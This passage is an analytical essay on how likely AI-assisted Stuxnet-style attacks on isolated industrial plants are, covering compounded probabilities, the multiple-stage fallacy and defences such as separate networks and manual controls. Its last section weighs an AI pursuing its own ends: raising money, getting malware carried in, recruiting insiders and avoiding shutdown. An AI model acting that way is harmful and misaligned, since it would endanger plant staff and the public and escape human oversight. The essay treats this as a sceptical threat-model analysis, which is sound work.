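The steps also depend on one another. Suppose half of all attackers are strong, with a 50 percent chance of entry and a 70 percent chance of having the process knowledge, and half are weak, with a 10 percent chance of each. The averages are 30 percent for entry and 40 percent for knowledge, which multiply to 12 percent. But strong attackers pass both steps 35 percent of the time and weak ones 1 percent, so the overall chance of passing both is 18 percent. Staff who let malware into a plant are also more likely to be careless about its alarms and valves.

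The steps can also conflict. A small file is easier to bring into a plant unnoticed, but it can't contain a capable AI model, so the malware may be less able to handle unexpected conditions once it is inside.

### The objection to multiplying guesses

Dubber and Lazar distrust this way of reasoning. They complain that AI safety researchers compound conditional probabilities without an evidence-based account of how a danger would lead to actual harm. They think this encourages people to wait for clearer signs before acting. Their remedy is to describe step by step a concrete path from existing technology to a serious threat.

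Another objection is that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *the multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 percent chance, which put the chance of passing all six below 2 percent. After Trump had passed four, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Part of the problem was that a candidate who has passed four hard stages is evidently stronger than the forecaster first thought.

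The other part is a reluctance to give high probabilities. The Alignment Forum page *multiple stage fallacy* points out that market prices of around 75 percent for Trump's nomination implied about an 80 percent chance that he would win enough delegates and a 90 percent chance that he would then get through the convention. Such numbers look overconfident when written down. But a cautious forecaster who never goes above 80 percent will give any chain of ten steps at most about an 11 percent chance, even if most of the steps are nearly certain.

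People can make the opposite mistake, overestimating the likelihood of something by counting the ways it could happen. The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* observes that adding up many slightly overestimated probabilities produces a large total. If an AI had ten ways into a plant, each with a 1 percent chance of working, rating each at 5 percent would give a sum of 50 percent instead of 10. The post notes that in practice people seldom do the sum and simply say that there are many independent routes. The claim that an AI would find some way in is an argument of this kind.

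Multiplying conditional probabilities remains valid despite these objections, but the result can be wrong if the inputs are wrong or if the estimate treats a step as necessary when an attacker could bypass it. For example, an attacker who disabled a plant's controllers beyond repair would do serious harm without defeating a relief valve.

Murray and colleagues publish their estimates so that specialists can see exactly where they disagree, and they advise against using the numbers for decisions yet. They also admit that their models do not fully capture how success at one stage makes success at a later stage more likely. The invented example above is even less reliable as a forecast, but its main lesson does not depend on the numbers. An attack that requires several steps can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step, so it matters a great deal whether AI improves that step or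 a different one.

Dubber and Lazar are right that a low probability doesn't justify doing nothing. Several of the measures they recommend, including separate networks, manual controls and mechanical safeguards, would reduce the chance of entry or of damage, the two steps that limit the total probability in the example. Owners can improve these measures without knowing how capable the next AI model will be.

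### How the argument from Stuxnet fares for each attacker

The argument at the beginning depends on premises about what happened at Natanz, whether AI can match the attackers' skills, and whether it can obtain their other resources or do without them.

The premise about Natanz is strong for every attacker, because it concerns the past and the evidence for it, though circumstantial, is fairly good.

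The premise about skill is now fairly strong for programming and working with unfamiliar controllers, and it gets stronger with each new generation of models. It is weaker for the engineering judgement that Stuxnet's makers needed, because no public test has measured whether an AI can damage real, well-protected machinery that it can study only from outside. The premise matters most for a small group, which can't hire the specialists that a state already employs.

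The premise about resources is the weak one, but how much that matters depends on the attacker. It hardly matters for a state, which already has the resources and doesn't need AI to provide them. The conclusion that a state using AI could damage an isolated plant is therefore well supported, but at least one state could already do this without AI. AI increases the number of plants a state could prepare to attack, and perhaps the number of states that could try.

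With AI's help, a small group could cause such damage in some cases. An insider at an ordinary plant would give the group access and knowledge of the plant, which are the two things AI is worst at supplying, and AI could plausibly make up for much of what else is missing. Without an insider, the group would depend on careless contractors and whatever documents were available. It would probably fail against a secret or well-guarded plant.

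The premise is weakest for an AI acting on its own ends. The AI would have to find money, get its malware carried in, learn details that nobody has put online and test its plan without its own equipment, all before anyone noticed and shut it down. Each of these may be possible, and unwitting carriers make entry easier than it first appears. But no AI is known to have done even two of them together for its own purposes, and the argument includes no reason why an AI would choose a target so much harder than the alternatives. Evidence that an AI had recruited a knowing insider, or had kept a secret project going for months, would strengthen the premise far more than another high score in a cyber range.
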